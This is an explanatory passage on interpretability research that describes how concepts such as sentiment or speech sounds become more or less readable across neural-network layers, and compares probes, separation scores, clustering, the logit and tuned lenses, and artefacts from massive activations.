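# How concepts appear, fade and reappear across the layers of neural networks

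## What it means for a concept to be present at a layer

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they have no labels explaining what they represent. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of trained networks, try to find out which properties of the input can be identified from the activations at each layer. Here, a concept is any property that people can label, such as the speech sound in a stretch of audio, the kind of animal in a photograph, the truth of a statement or the harmfulness of a request.

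A concept's depth profile plots how well the concept can be read at each layer, from the first to the last. Many profiles peak somewhere in the middle and then fall, although one might expect them to climb as the network gets closer to an answer. Some fall and then recover, which makes a dip. Whether a dip means that the network lost the concept and got it back depends on what counts as reading it.

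### Vectors, directions and probes

When a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, processes "I loved this film." or "I hated this film.", it cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and keeps one activation vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a residual stream, the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and everything earlier layers have added at that position. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back. Inside the layer, attention heads copy information between positions, while a feed-forward part works on each position separately. Since layers only add to the stream, whatever one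 layer adds stays there until another adds something that cancels it.

To look for sentiment at layer $\ell$, a researcher runs many positive and many negative sentences through the model, records the vectors $h_\ell$ at a chosen position, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$u_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,+} - \bar h_\ell^{\,-}$$

The result is a concept direction. Projecting the vector of a new sentence onto $u_\ell$ gives a score that should be high for praise and low for complaint. A linear probe gets to much the same place by training. It is a simple classifier,

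$$p(\text{positive} \mid h_\ell) = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ while the network stays as it is. The probe's success on sentences it has not seen measures the decodability of sentiment at that layer.

This works well for sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) built short film reviews from a template and computed the direction in several ways at the first layer of GPT-2 small. The difference of averages and the weights of a trained probe had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction; a random direction scored about 0.005. A clustering method that did not use the labels gave a direction whose cosine similarity to the others was between 0.73 and 0.88. The direction also affects the model's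 output. When they added a negative multiple of it to the residual stream, which is known as steering, the model continued a glowing review with increasingly negative remarks. The models studied were small, GPT-2 and the Pythia family up to 2.8 billion parameters.

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that high-level concepts in general behave like this. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give the classic example, in which the step from "queen" to "king" should be parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". They add that the alignment rarely becomes perfect in realistic settings.

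### The expectation of a steady rise

The idea of putting a probe on every layer and comparing the scores goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The paper's main subject was ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw pixels had an error rate of 99%. The error fell to 94% after the first of the network's sixteen blocks, 76% after the seventh, and 31% after the last. It rose only once, from 76% to 77% at the eighth block, where the network halves the resolution of its internal image. Inception v3, another image classifier, showed the same gradual improvement, and so did a small network for handwritten digits, apart from what the paper calls a "minor kink".

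Alain and Bengio explained the rise in linear separability with depth as a by-product of training. In their account, training directly requires only the last layer to produce a linearly separable representation, which the final classifier needs, and the earlier layers become more separable as a result. They found the regularity surprising and thought it deserved further investigation.

This explanation depends on the probed concept being what the network was trained to output, as it was in these experiments. A language model trained to predict the next word doesn't need to make sentiment readable at its last layer, so the explanation doesn't imply that sentiment should keep getting easier to read from layer to layer. Training also doesn't account for all of the readability. In the digit network, layers with random weights already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

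Later work on other concepts has not found a general rise. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, fitted probes for 58 properties of words, including frequency, concreteness and valence (how positive a word is), in ten open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They scored each layer by how much better its probe performed than an identical one trained on shuffled ratings. The final layer was not the best for any property in any model. In the models that generate text, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network. Scores peaked early for frequency and later for valence.

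Curves can rise abruptly. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the readability of the answer rises from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. Some curves have more than one peak. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, found this for the separation of concepts in language models, and others found it for phonetic content in speech models.

### Information and accessibility

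A rising curve was already a puzzle in 2016, because a standard theorem seems to forbid it. The mutual information $I(C;H)$ between a concept $C$ and a set of activations $H$ is the number of bits by which knowing $H$ reduces uncertainty about $C$, for an observer with unlimited computing power. With equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, sentiment is worth at most one bit. If each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before and from nothing else, the data-processing inequality applies:

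$$I(C; H_{\ell+1}) \le I(C; H_\ell)$$

Here $H_\ell$ is the whole layer, which in a transformer means the vectors at all positions together. A layer can preserve or lose information about the concept, but it cannot add any that the previous layer lacked.

Alain and Bengio resolve the conflict by distinguishing whether information is present from how easily it can be used. A photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal printout of the image file both contain enough information to determine whether a lion is present, but a person on the savannah could find out in time only from the photograph. Deeper layers make the answer easier to extract, and the probe's error reflects this.

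Strict loss of information seems to be rare in language models. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointed out that if no two sentences produce the same vectors, then the vectors of BERT, a widely used language model of the time, contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself. They had to assume that no two sentences produce the same vectors, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this premise for transformers that read from left to right. In these models, different prompts give different final vectors at the last token with probability one, both at random initialisation and after any finite amount of ordinary training. The theorem requires smooth components, and rounding the numbers (quantization)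 can break it. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts that gave the same vector.

Many image classifiers, by contrast, use an activation function that sets all negative numbers to zero, so different inputs can produce the same output. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of a layer's input a linear decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output in nine image classifiers. In seven of them, the recoverable share fell from nearly everything at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last, counting only layers that process more than one pixel at a time. These shares are lower bounds, because larger decoders recover more. Even so, as the class of the picture becomes easier to read in deeper layers, the rest of the picture becomes harder to reconstruct.

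What is needed, then, is a measure of information for an observer with limited means. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied one. Fix a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer may use, for instance all linear probes. The usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is the improvement that the activations bring to the best predictor in the family:

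$$I_{\mathcal V}(H \to C) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](C)\big] \; - \; \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log f[H](C)\big]$$

The first term is the average loss of the best predictor that sees nothing, and the second is the loss of the best predictor that sees $H$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, the formula reduces to ordinary mutual information. If it contains only simple functions, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. When the public key is known, a message and its encrypted copy carry the same information in the ordinary sense, but a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of it until the copy is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that such transformations only make existing information more usable.

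The same thing can happen to sentiment. Suppose the vector at some position records two facts, each as $+1$ or $-1$: the polarity $a$ of the adjective, and a marker $n$ that is $-1$ when the sentence contains "not". The sentiment is the product $a \cdot n$. If "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" are equally common, an unlimited observer can recover the full bit of sentiment from the vector, but the best linear probe of the form above recovers none of it, because no weighting of $a$ and $n$ improves on ignoring both and giving each sentiment a probability of one half. If the next layer computes the product and writes it into the stream as a third number, sentiment can be read perfectly with the probe. If a later layer cancels that number, the probe's accuracy falls back to chance. If a still later layer computes the product again, the profile shows a complete dip, even though the mutual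 information stays at one bit throughout.

GPT-2 small does something like the first half of this. Tigges and colleagues followed negated words, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", through the network. In the early layers, the sentiment score at that word was negative, as it would be for "doubt" alone. By the tenth layer, the score had changed sign in 96% of their 27 examples, measured along the direction that the clustering method found.

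Researchers disagree about which family of probes to use. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the strongest probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information. Using strong probes, they found that BERT's vectors yielded more about parts of speech than a control did in only five of eleven languages. But their theorem implies that the ideal probe would score the same on a whole layer as on the sentence itself, which leaves no depth profile to study. They end by calling for a formal account of "ease of extraction". A language model's depth profile therefore nearly always shows how accessible information is to a particular kind of probe. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a different measure, defined for an observer who learns from data. Under this measure, processing may also add information.

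A probe trained on a deeper layer alone can score lower than one trained on the embeddings, even if the layer has picked up context, because it has also lost some word identity. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes Hewitt and colleagues' 2021 proposal to train one probe on the embeddings and another on the embeddings joined to the deeper layer, then subtract the first score from the second. Measured this way, deeper layers add more than scoring each layer separately had suggested.

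### One position is not the whole layer

Most probes of language models read a single position, often the last token. The data-processing inequality doesn't limit the information at that position to what it held at the previous layer, because attention also draws on the vectors at other positions. In the two film sentences, the full stop has the same embedding, so at first it carries no information about sentiment. One attention head that copies from "loved" or "hated" is enough to give it the full bit.

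Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, measured a fall and recovery of this local kind. They trained transformers of the same design on the same text for different tasks, sorted the token vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and estimated how much a vector's cluster revealed about its input token. In a left-to-right model, which predicts the next word, this information fell steadily from layer to layer. In a masked model, which fills in hidden words, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues observe that the information in a whole layer cannot recover after falling, and conclude that the extra information came from other tokens in the context.

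That is the likely explanation, but the measurement does not prove it. A cluster label is a coarse summary of a vector, so a layer could also make the label more informative only by rearranging information already in the vector.

Interventions give direct evidence that sentiment travels between positions. Tigges and colleagues took film reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly and removed (ablated) the sentiment direction from every token at every layer, which lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. In a second task, which used stories about people who love or hate parties, they replaced activations with those from a story with the opposite sentiment. Doing this only at the commas weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 37%, and doing it only at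 the words before the commas weakened it by 38%. When they inserted more irrelevant text after one of these phrases, the model relied more on the punctuation mark at the end of the phrase.

### How a concept fades

A probe's score for a concept can fall from one layer to the next for several reasons:

- The concept moves to other positions, so that a probe on one token misses what now sits at a comma or a name.
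- A layer re-encodes it in a non-linear form, like the product of adjective and negation, which a linear probe cannot read.
- Larger signals hide it, because the vectors grow and scatter in other respects while the distance between positive and negative stays the same.
- A layer discards it, by cancelling it in the residual stream or by mapping different inputs to the same output.

Only discarding removes information from the layer as a whole. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of discarding in transformers, where some neurons and attention heads seem to read a signal and write its negative, though they caution that these components may delete information only under certain conditions. Growth is easier to document. *The Shape of Wisdom* examines vectors that get larger with depth, so it measures how tightly examples group together by dividing their scatter by the distance between the group centres.

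A concept's direction may also change between layers, so that a model separates positive from negative as cleanly at layer 20 as at layer 12, but along a different direction. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed the direction separately at every layer for 17 concepts in 29 open language models, then compared the directions at the start and end of the range of layers around a peak in separation. The mean cosine between the two directions was 0.285 over 493 pairs of concept and model. Estimation error can't explain a value that low, since the measured noise floor was 0.970. The comparison ignores sign, so it would count a complete reversal as no change.

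Yang and colleagues derived a formula that gives an idea of the damage. They consider a probe trained in one context and used in another, but the geometry is the same when a probe moves between layers. Under roughly bell-shaped scores its error is

$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u \rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\lVert u \rVert$ the distance between the class averages in the new place, $\sigma$ the spread of the examples along the probe's direction, and $\alpha$ the cosine between the old direction and the new one. Take a layer where a freshly trained probe errs about 2% of the time. With a cosine of 0.285, and assuming equal spread in both directions and a readjusted threshold, a probe carried over from the earlier layer errs about 28% of the time. Training a new probe at the later layer brings the error back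 to 2%.

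## Measuring how readable a concept is at each layer

Researchers use four main methods to measure how readable a concept is at each layer: a linear probe trained at every layer, a separation score, clustering, and the logit lens. These methods measure different properties of the activations, so across the same layers, one method's scores can stay flat while another's drop sharply and then recover.

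### A fresh probe at every layer

Researchers can train a separate linear probe on each layer's activations, using the same labelled examples for every layer, to get one decodability score per layer. *From FusHa to Folk* (2026), a study of Arabic language models, describes this set-up as standard.

The recipe also works when the concept is a number. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used its choices to compute a preference score for each task. They then trained linear probes at 20 layers, from 3% to 95% of the way through the model, to predict the scores from the vector at the token that closes the user's message. On held-out tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly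 to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, with a maximum of 0.825 at layer 32, and declined slowly after that.

A probe can score high at layer 32 even if that layer does nothing with the preference. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so a probe can succeed many layers after the model has finished computing the concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore traces how a concept forms using the layer where the average probe score of the positive examples rises most steeply, rather than the layer with the highest accuracy. This is a reasonable choice, but each layer has its own probe, so some of a rise in raw scores could come from a change in the probes' scale.

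### The separation score

A separation score needs labelled examples too, but no training. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry used 250 pairs of texts per concept, ran them through each model and took the vector at the last token. The score at layer $\ell$ is

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_\ell^{\,+} - \bar h_\ell^{\,-} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_\ell^{+} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_\ell^{-}\right)}}$$

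The numerator is the distance between the two class averages (centroids). $\Sigma_\ell^{+}$ and $\Sigma_\ell^{-}$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the variances along all coordinates to give each class's total variance. The denominator is the square root of the mean of these two totals, so the score measures how far apart the classes are relative to their spread.

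Take three neighbouring layers of an imaginary model. At layers 10, 11 and 12 the centroid distances are 6, 6 and 12, and the mean total variances are 36, 144 and 100. The separations are

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{36}} = 1.0, \qquad \frac{6}{\sqrt{144}} = 0.5, \qquad \frac{12}{\sqrt{100}} = 1.2,$$

which is a peak, a dip and a higher peak. The class averages didn't come any closer together at layer 11. The score fell only because the examples scattered more.

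Real curves have small wiggles, so Henry uses a detector to decide which peaks count:

1. It finds the local maxima of the curve, at least two layers apart, and keeps those with a prominence of at least 0.5% of the curve's highest value. Prominence is the height of a peak above the higher of the two low points beside it.
2. It takes the lowest point between each pair of neighbouring peaks, which Henry calls a saddle point, as the boundary between two regions.
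3. It merges two neighbouring regions if the valley between them is shallower than 3% of the highest value.

If separation is lower before layer 10 and after layer 12, the example passes easily. The highest value is 1.2, so the prominence floor is 0.006 and the valley threshold is 0.036. The smaller peak is 0.5 above the valley, so the detector reports two regions with a boundary at layer 11.

The 3% rule matters most for dips because it removes shallow valleys even when the peaks on both sides are above the floor. Neither threshold comes from theory. Henry describes the 0.5% floor as an initial empirical choice and has not validated the settings against known concept boundaries. The number of peaks reported for a concept always depends on settings like these. In GPT-2-XL, lowering the floor from 10% to 0.5% raised the number of regions found from seven to ten across seven concepts.

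The score is also only a rough guide to how well a probe could do. Henry points out that two layers with equal separation can differ in how well the best classifier would separate the classes, because the denominator counts scatter in every direction, including directions unrelated to the concept. In the example, suppose that the scatter at layer 10 is the same in each of 36 directions, with a variance of 1, and that the scores are bell-shaped. The class averages are then six standard deviations apart along the concept direction, and a linear probe misclassifies about 0.1% of examples. Layer 11 has 108 units of extra variance, which makes the separation 0.5 whichever directions the variance lies in. If all of it lies in one direction unrelated to the concept, a fresh probe can ignore that direction and still misclassify only about 0.1% of examples. If all of it lies along the concept direction,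 the best probe misclassifies about 39%.

Fitted probes and class averages sometimes give different results in practice. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) compared three ways of finding a concept direction in a vision model for recognising individual animals. Two of them, logistic regression and a support vector machine, fit a linear boundary to the labelled examples, and the third takes the difference between the class averages. The two fitted probes gave nearly the same scores at every layer, but the difference of averages did much worse. For the animal's sex, it never scored above 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike the difference of averages, a fitted probe can tilt away from directions with a lot of irrelevant scatter. The difference of averages did work well for sentiment in GPT-2 small, where it almost coincided with the trained probe.

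### Clustering and mutual information

Probes and separation scores use the labels from the start. Clustering first groups the activations without any labels, and only then checks whether the groups match the concept. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, applied this to wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns from unlabelled audio. For speech sounds (phones), they did the following at each layer:

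1. They cut recordings into phones with the help of time-aligned transcripts, and averaged the activations over the middle third of each phone, because its edges blend into the neighbouring sounds.
2. They sorted about 187,000 of these vectors into 500 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places 500 centres so that the vectors lie close to their nearest centre.
3. They assigned about 7,600 new vectors to the nearest centre, and compared the cluster of each one with its phone label.

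The comparison uses the mutual information between cluster $K$ and label $C$:

$$I(C;K) = \sum_{c,k} p(c,k)\,\log\frac{p(c,k)}{p(c)\,p(k)}$$

The result is zero if knowing the cluster doesn't help guess the phone. With the 39 phones in this study, it can't exceed about 3.6 in natural-logarithm units, or 5.2 bits. Like other scores based on clusters, it can rise from one layer to the next.

Pasad and colleagues wanted to avoid training classifiers, since a probe's score depends on the probe's design. Clustering also involves design choices, above all the number of clusters. Pasad and colleagues used 500 clusters for 39 phones, while *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) used 47 for 47 classes of texture, at five layers in each of 12 image networks. The texture study also corrected its estimates of mutual information for small samples,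 which tend to inflate them.

### Decodable and clusterable are different properties

A probe can pick out one direction and ignore the rest. A clustering algorithm uses distances in the whole space, so it finds whatever makes the largest differences between examples. The imaginary model shows the consequence. Let the extra scatter at layer 11 lie in a single direction unrelated to the concept, let the scatter at layer 12 be equal in all 36 directions again, and sort the examples at each layer into two clusters:

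| Layer | Separation | Error of a fresh probe | Information in two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.99 bits |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0 bits |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.02% | 1.00 bits |

At layer 11 the algorithm splits the examples along the wide direction, because this reduces the distances within clusters far more than splitting them by class would. Each cluster then contains both classes equally. Clusterability therefore falls to zero and then recovers, while the separation halves and the probe shows no dip. With many more clusters, the algorithm would cut the wide direction into slices and eventually divide those by class as well, which is one reason to use more clusters than labels.

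Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, found a milder version of this in real image classifiers. They built a dataset of 13 broad classes, each made up of four narrower ones, and trained a ResNet-50 on the broad labels alone. For this comparison, they used a version that assigned the narrow classes to the broad ones at random. At each layer, they measured how accurately a linear probe could identify the narrow classes, whose labels the network had never seen, and how well clusters within each broad class matched those classes. They scored the match with mutual information adjusted for chance and with purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster.

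Probe accuracy and clustering scores both rose with depth overall. Probe accuracy rose almost without interruption, while the clustering scores fluctuated, even between layers of the same block. The layers with the best probe accuracy did not necessarily cluster best. In VGG-16, an older design, clusterability peaked at the first of the three final fully connected layers and was lower in the other two.

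The training objective can also affect the two properties differently. Nguyen and Kornblith studied networks that earlier researchers had trained on the ImageNet photo collection with nine different losses. Softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss, had produced the features that worked best with linear classifiers on new datasets, but several other losses produced better clusters.

Clusters also call for some care because their members can change when a network is retrained. When Nguyen and Kornblith retrained the same network from a different random start, the clustering score followed much the same curve over the layers, but the images in each cluster changed considerably, and most of the clusters were not reproduced.

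### Finding concepts in BERT without choosing them first

Clustering can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe finds only the concept it has labels for. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) took about 210,000 word occurrences from news sentences, collected their vectors at the embedding layer and at each of BERT's 12 layers, and clustered each layer separately. Their algorithm starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the scatter within clusters, until 1,000 remain.

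Three annotators then read 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 of them (87%) to be meaningful. Some were finer than any standard set of labels. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and a neighbouring cluster in the hierarchy contained decimal numbers used for sums of money. Part-of-speech tags would label both as cardinal numbers. Another cluster mixed words for female relatives with jobs such as maid and nanny, and included "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff that didn't mention women.

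Annotating every layer by hand was impractical, so Dalvi and colleagues used automatic labels to compare layers. They counted a cluster as matching a label if at least 90% of its words had that label. Clusters of words that share a string of letters dominated the embedding layer and became steadily rarer in higher layers. Clusters that matched parts of speech or grammatical phrases were rare in the lower layers and common in the middle and upper ones. Clusters of words with related dictionary meanings, such as family relations, were most common in the lowest layers and declined after the middle layers.

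Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the procedure on seven 12-layer models, including BERT, and found mostly the same pattern. Grammatical labels matched best around layers 8 to 10. The exception was ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer and had much flatter profiles. Changing the number of clusters didn't alter the trends.

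The 90% rule makes these profiles coarser than mutual information would. A cluster that is 89% nouns does not count as a match, and neither does one split evenly between singular and plural nouns if the labels separate the two. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share of matching clusters at the last layer rose from 30% to 50%. A fall in such a profile can therefore mean that the clusters have become mixed, or only that they now group words more finely or coarsely than the labels do.

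### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The fourth instrument needs no labelled examples, only a prompt and the model's own output step. At the end of a transformer, that step rescales the final vector (LayerNorm) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same to a vector from a middle layer. Since each layer adds its output $F$ to the residual stream, the model's real logits are

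$$\text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]\,W_U,$$

and the logit lens sets the sum over the remaining layers to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U.$$

This method gives a probability for every possible next token at a given layer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, explains the result as the prediction the model would make if processing stopped at that layer. To get a depth profile for sentiment, one could take the prompt "I loved this film. It was" and plot the probability of "great" at each layer.

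This only works for concepts that have an obvious word. Henry notes that credibility, refusal and moral valence have none, and therefore uses class averages. Even when a concept has a word, the word's probability can fall because later layers raise the probability of other words, while a probe still reads the concept well. PatchLens also warns that information the model uses later may never appear among the top tokens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies cases where adding a vector to the activations steers the model even though the logit lens doesn't reveal the answer. It then trained a small non-linear probe on the activations, and an identical one on shuffled labels. Without this comparison, the study would have wrongly counted object colour as decodable in all six models.

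The logit lens also has a more basic weakness, which is that middle layers don't have to represent information in the format the output step uses. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top guess was often the last token the model had read.

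Their tuned lens inserts a learned translation for each layer before the output step:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's format into that of the final layer. The vector $b_\ell$ approximates what the remaining layers add on average, which the logit lens takes to be zero. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the full model's final probabilities, without changing the model. It requires only ordinary text, about 65 million tokens in the paper's set-up. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth, and its predictions mostly converged smoothly on the final output.

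The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's own final output, so it doesn't measure whether a layer contains the right answer. If the model's output is false, training adjusts the lens to predict that falsehood from the middle layers. A probe trained on statements labeled true or false could give a very different profile across layers for the same prompts.

### Retrained probes and carried probes

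A profile can use a new readout at each layer or the same readout at every layer. Standard probing, the separation score and clustering start afresh at each layer, and the tuned lens learns a new translation for each one. The logit lens applies the last layer's readout at every layer. A monitor that learns a direction at one layer and uses it to score activations at others also reuses a single readout.

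If a probe retrained at each layer loses accuracy, the concept has become harder to read linearly at that layer. A probe carried over from another layer may lose accuracy simply because the concept's direction has changed, and only a new probe trained at the same layer can show whether that is the reason.

Gilg and colleagues trained a probe to read preferences at each of 20 layers, then tested it on the activations of all the others. Probes from layer 26 onwards worked almost as well on one another's layers as on their own. Early probes did badly on late activations, and late probes did badly on early ones, although a fresh probe could read preferences at all of these depths. A wrong threshold or a uniform growth of the vectors can't explain the failure, because they measured performance by correlation, which doesn't change if all the scores shift or stretch together. Instead, the probes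 used different directions, with those from layers 2 to 17 close to perpendicular to those from layers 29 to 59. Testing only an early probe would have made the preference seem to fade in the second half of the network, where it was easiest to read.

A readout trained on one layer usually works almost as well on nearby layers. Belrose and colleagues applied each tuned-lens translation for Pythia 12B to the other layers and measured how much its prediction loss increased. The increase was small between nearby layers and larger between layers whose activations differed in their overall pattern of variation. From about layer 5 onwards, two coordinates of this model's residual stream vary far more than all the others. Translations trained on layers where those two coordinates dominate also did worse on the earliest layers than translations from the earliest layers did on later ones.

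## When a dip comes from the measurement

In the three-layer example, 108 units of extra variance halved the separation at layer 11. But a fresh probe showed no dip, as long as all of that variance lay along one direction unrelated to the concept. Deleting that direction from every vector returns the total variance to about 36 and the separation to $6/\sqrt{36} = 1.0$. The corrected curve is 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, which also has no dip.

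More generally, if a share $w$ of the variance within the classes lies along such a direction, then

$$S_{\text{measured}} = S_{\text{without the direction}} \times \sqrt{1-w}.$$

In the example, $w$ is 108/144, or 0.75, which halves the score. A share of 97% would divide it by almost 6, and a share of 99.7% by 18. Shares this large occur in real language models, mostly in the middle layers.

### Massive activations

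The main cause is a few very large activations in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) were the first to describe them in detail, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. At a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, the largest activation was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. At most four of roughly 40,000 activations qualified. The massive activations were in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared at layer 2, stayed nearly constant until layer 30, and then faded.

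The model depends on these numbers, but it uses them as constants that have little to do with what the text is about. When Sun and colleagues set the four to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks dropped from 69% to 37%. When they instead replaced the four with their average values over other texts, accuracy didn't change.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge within one layer and then keep a stable direction. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues traced the onset to a single input channel of one feed-forward part. When the channel's value passes a certain level, that part produces the huge output. In a curve that divides by total variance, this jump can look like the sudden loss of a concept.

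Whether massive activations affect a profile depends on which tokens the researcher reads. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token has them, so a score computed at the last token is unaffected by them. In LLaMA2-7B the first full stop has them too, and it is often the last token of a one-sentence text. Suppose every text in a dataset ends in a full stop and half also contain an earlier one. One coordinate of the final vector is then near 2,500 in half the texts and small in the others, which gives it a variance of about 1.6 million. If each of the other 4,000 or so coordinates typically varies by half a unit, their variances add up to only about 1,000, so the difference in punctuation would swamp any difference due to the concept.

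Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten open models when all token positions were counted. Leaving out the first position cut this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so skipping the first token doesn't solve the problem in every model.

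Delisle and Tan studied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many learned features. One trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but left unexplained 33% of the variance outside the direction in which activations vary most. To fix this, they remove that direction before training and add it back afterwards.

Removing the widest direction also works for depth profiles, but that direction may carry the concept. One check is to train a fresh probe before and after the removal. If the direction doesn't carry the concept, the probe's accuracy should barely change. Henry warns that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the total variance, and also reports a second curve called coherence, the share of variance along the widest direction of both classes together. High coherence with low separation is a sign that the widest direction doesn't separate the classes.

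### Compression valleys

A related dip appears in a measure that involves no concept at all. Stack the vectors of all tokens in a prompt into a matrix $X$ with singular values $\sigma_j$, and let $p_j$ be the share of the total squared length that lies along the $j$-th direction:

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

This entropy is high if the vectors spread over many directions and close to zero if one direction dominates. In many language models it drops sharply in the early layers, stays low through the middle and rises again near the end. Researchers call this a compression valley. An earlier explanation was that the model removes irrelevant information in those layers.

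Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one massive activation is enough to produce the valley. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the summed squared lengths of all the others. The largest share is then at least

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}.$$

If a prompt has 1,001 tokens and the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, then $M$ is 1,000 times $R$, and one direction holds at least 99.9% of the total. The entropy must collapse, even if the other 1,000 vectors don't change.

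To test the cause, the researchers deleted what the feed-forward part of Llama 3 8B's first layer adds to the first token. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The deletion also removed the model's attention sinks, which are attention heads that direct most of their attention to the first token. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several steps, and the dip in entropy disappeared only when the researchers ablated every step. In some models, attention sinks remained even though the compression was gone. Gemma 7B produces the same imbalance between the first token's vector and the others by shrinking the others instead of enlarging the first.

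Linear probes showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy on question-answering and sentence-classification tasks peaking between 25% and 75% of relative depth, inside the valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression makes concepts easier to read. That may be true, but the ablations measured entropy, attention and vector length, not probe accuracy, so they don't show that probes would do worse without the valley. The geometry of one token may instead have little effect on what a probe can read from the others.

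Advice on which layer to use also differs. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) found the same pattern in Evo, a model of DNA sequences, and took its features from the layer just before the compression began.

### Whitening

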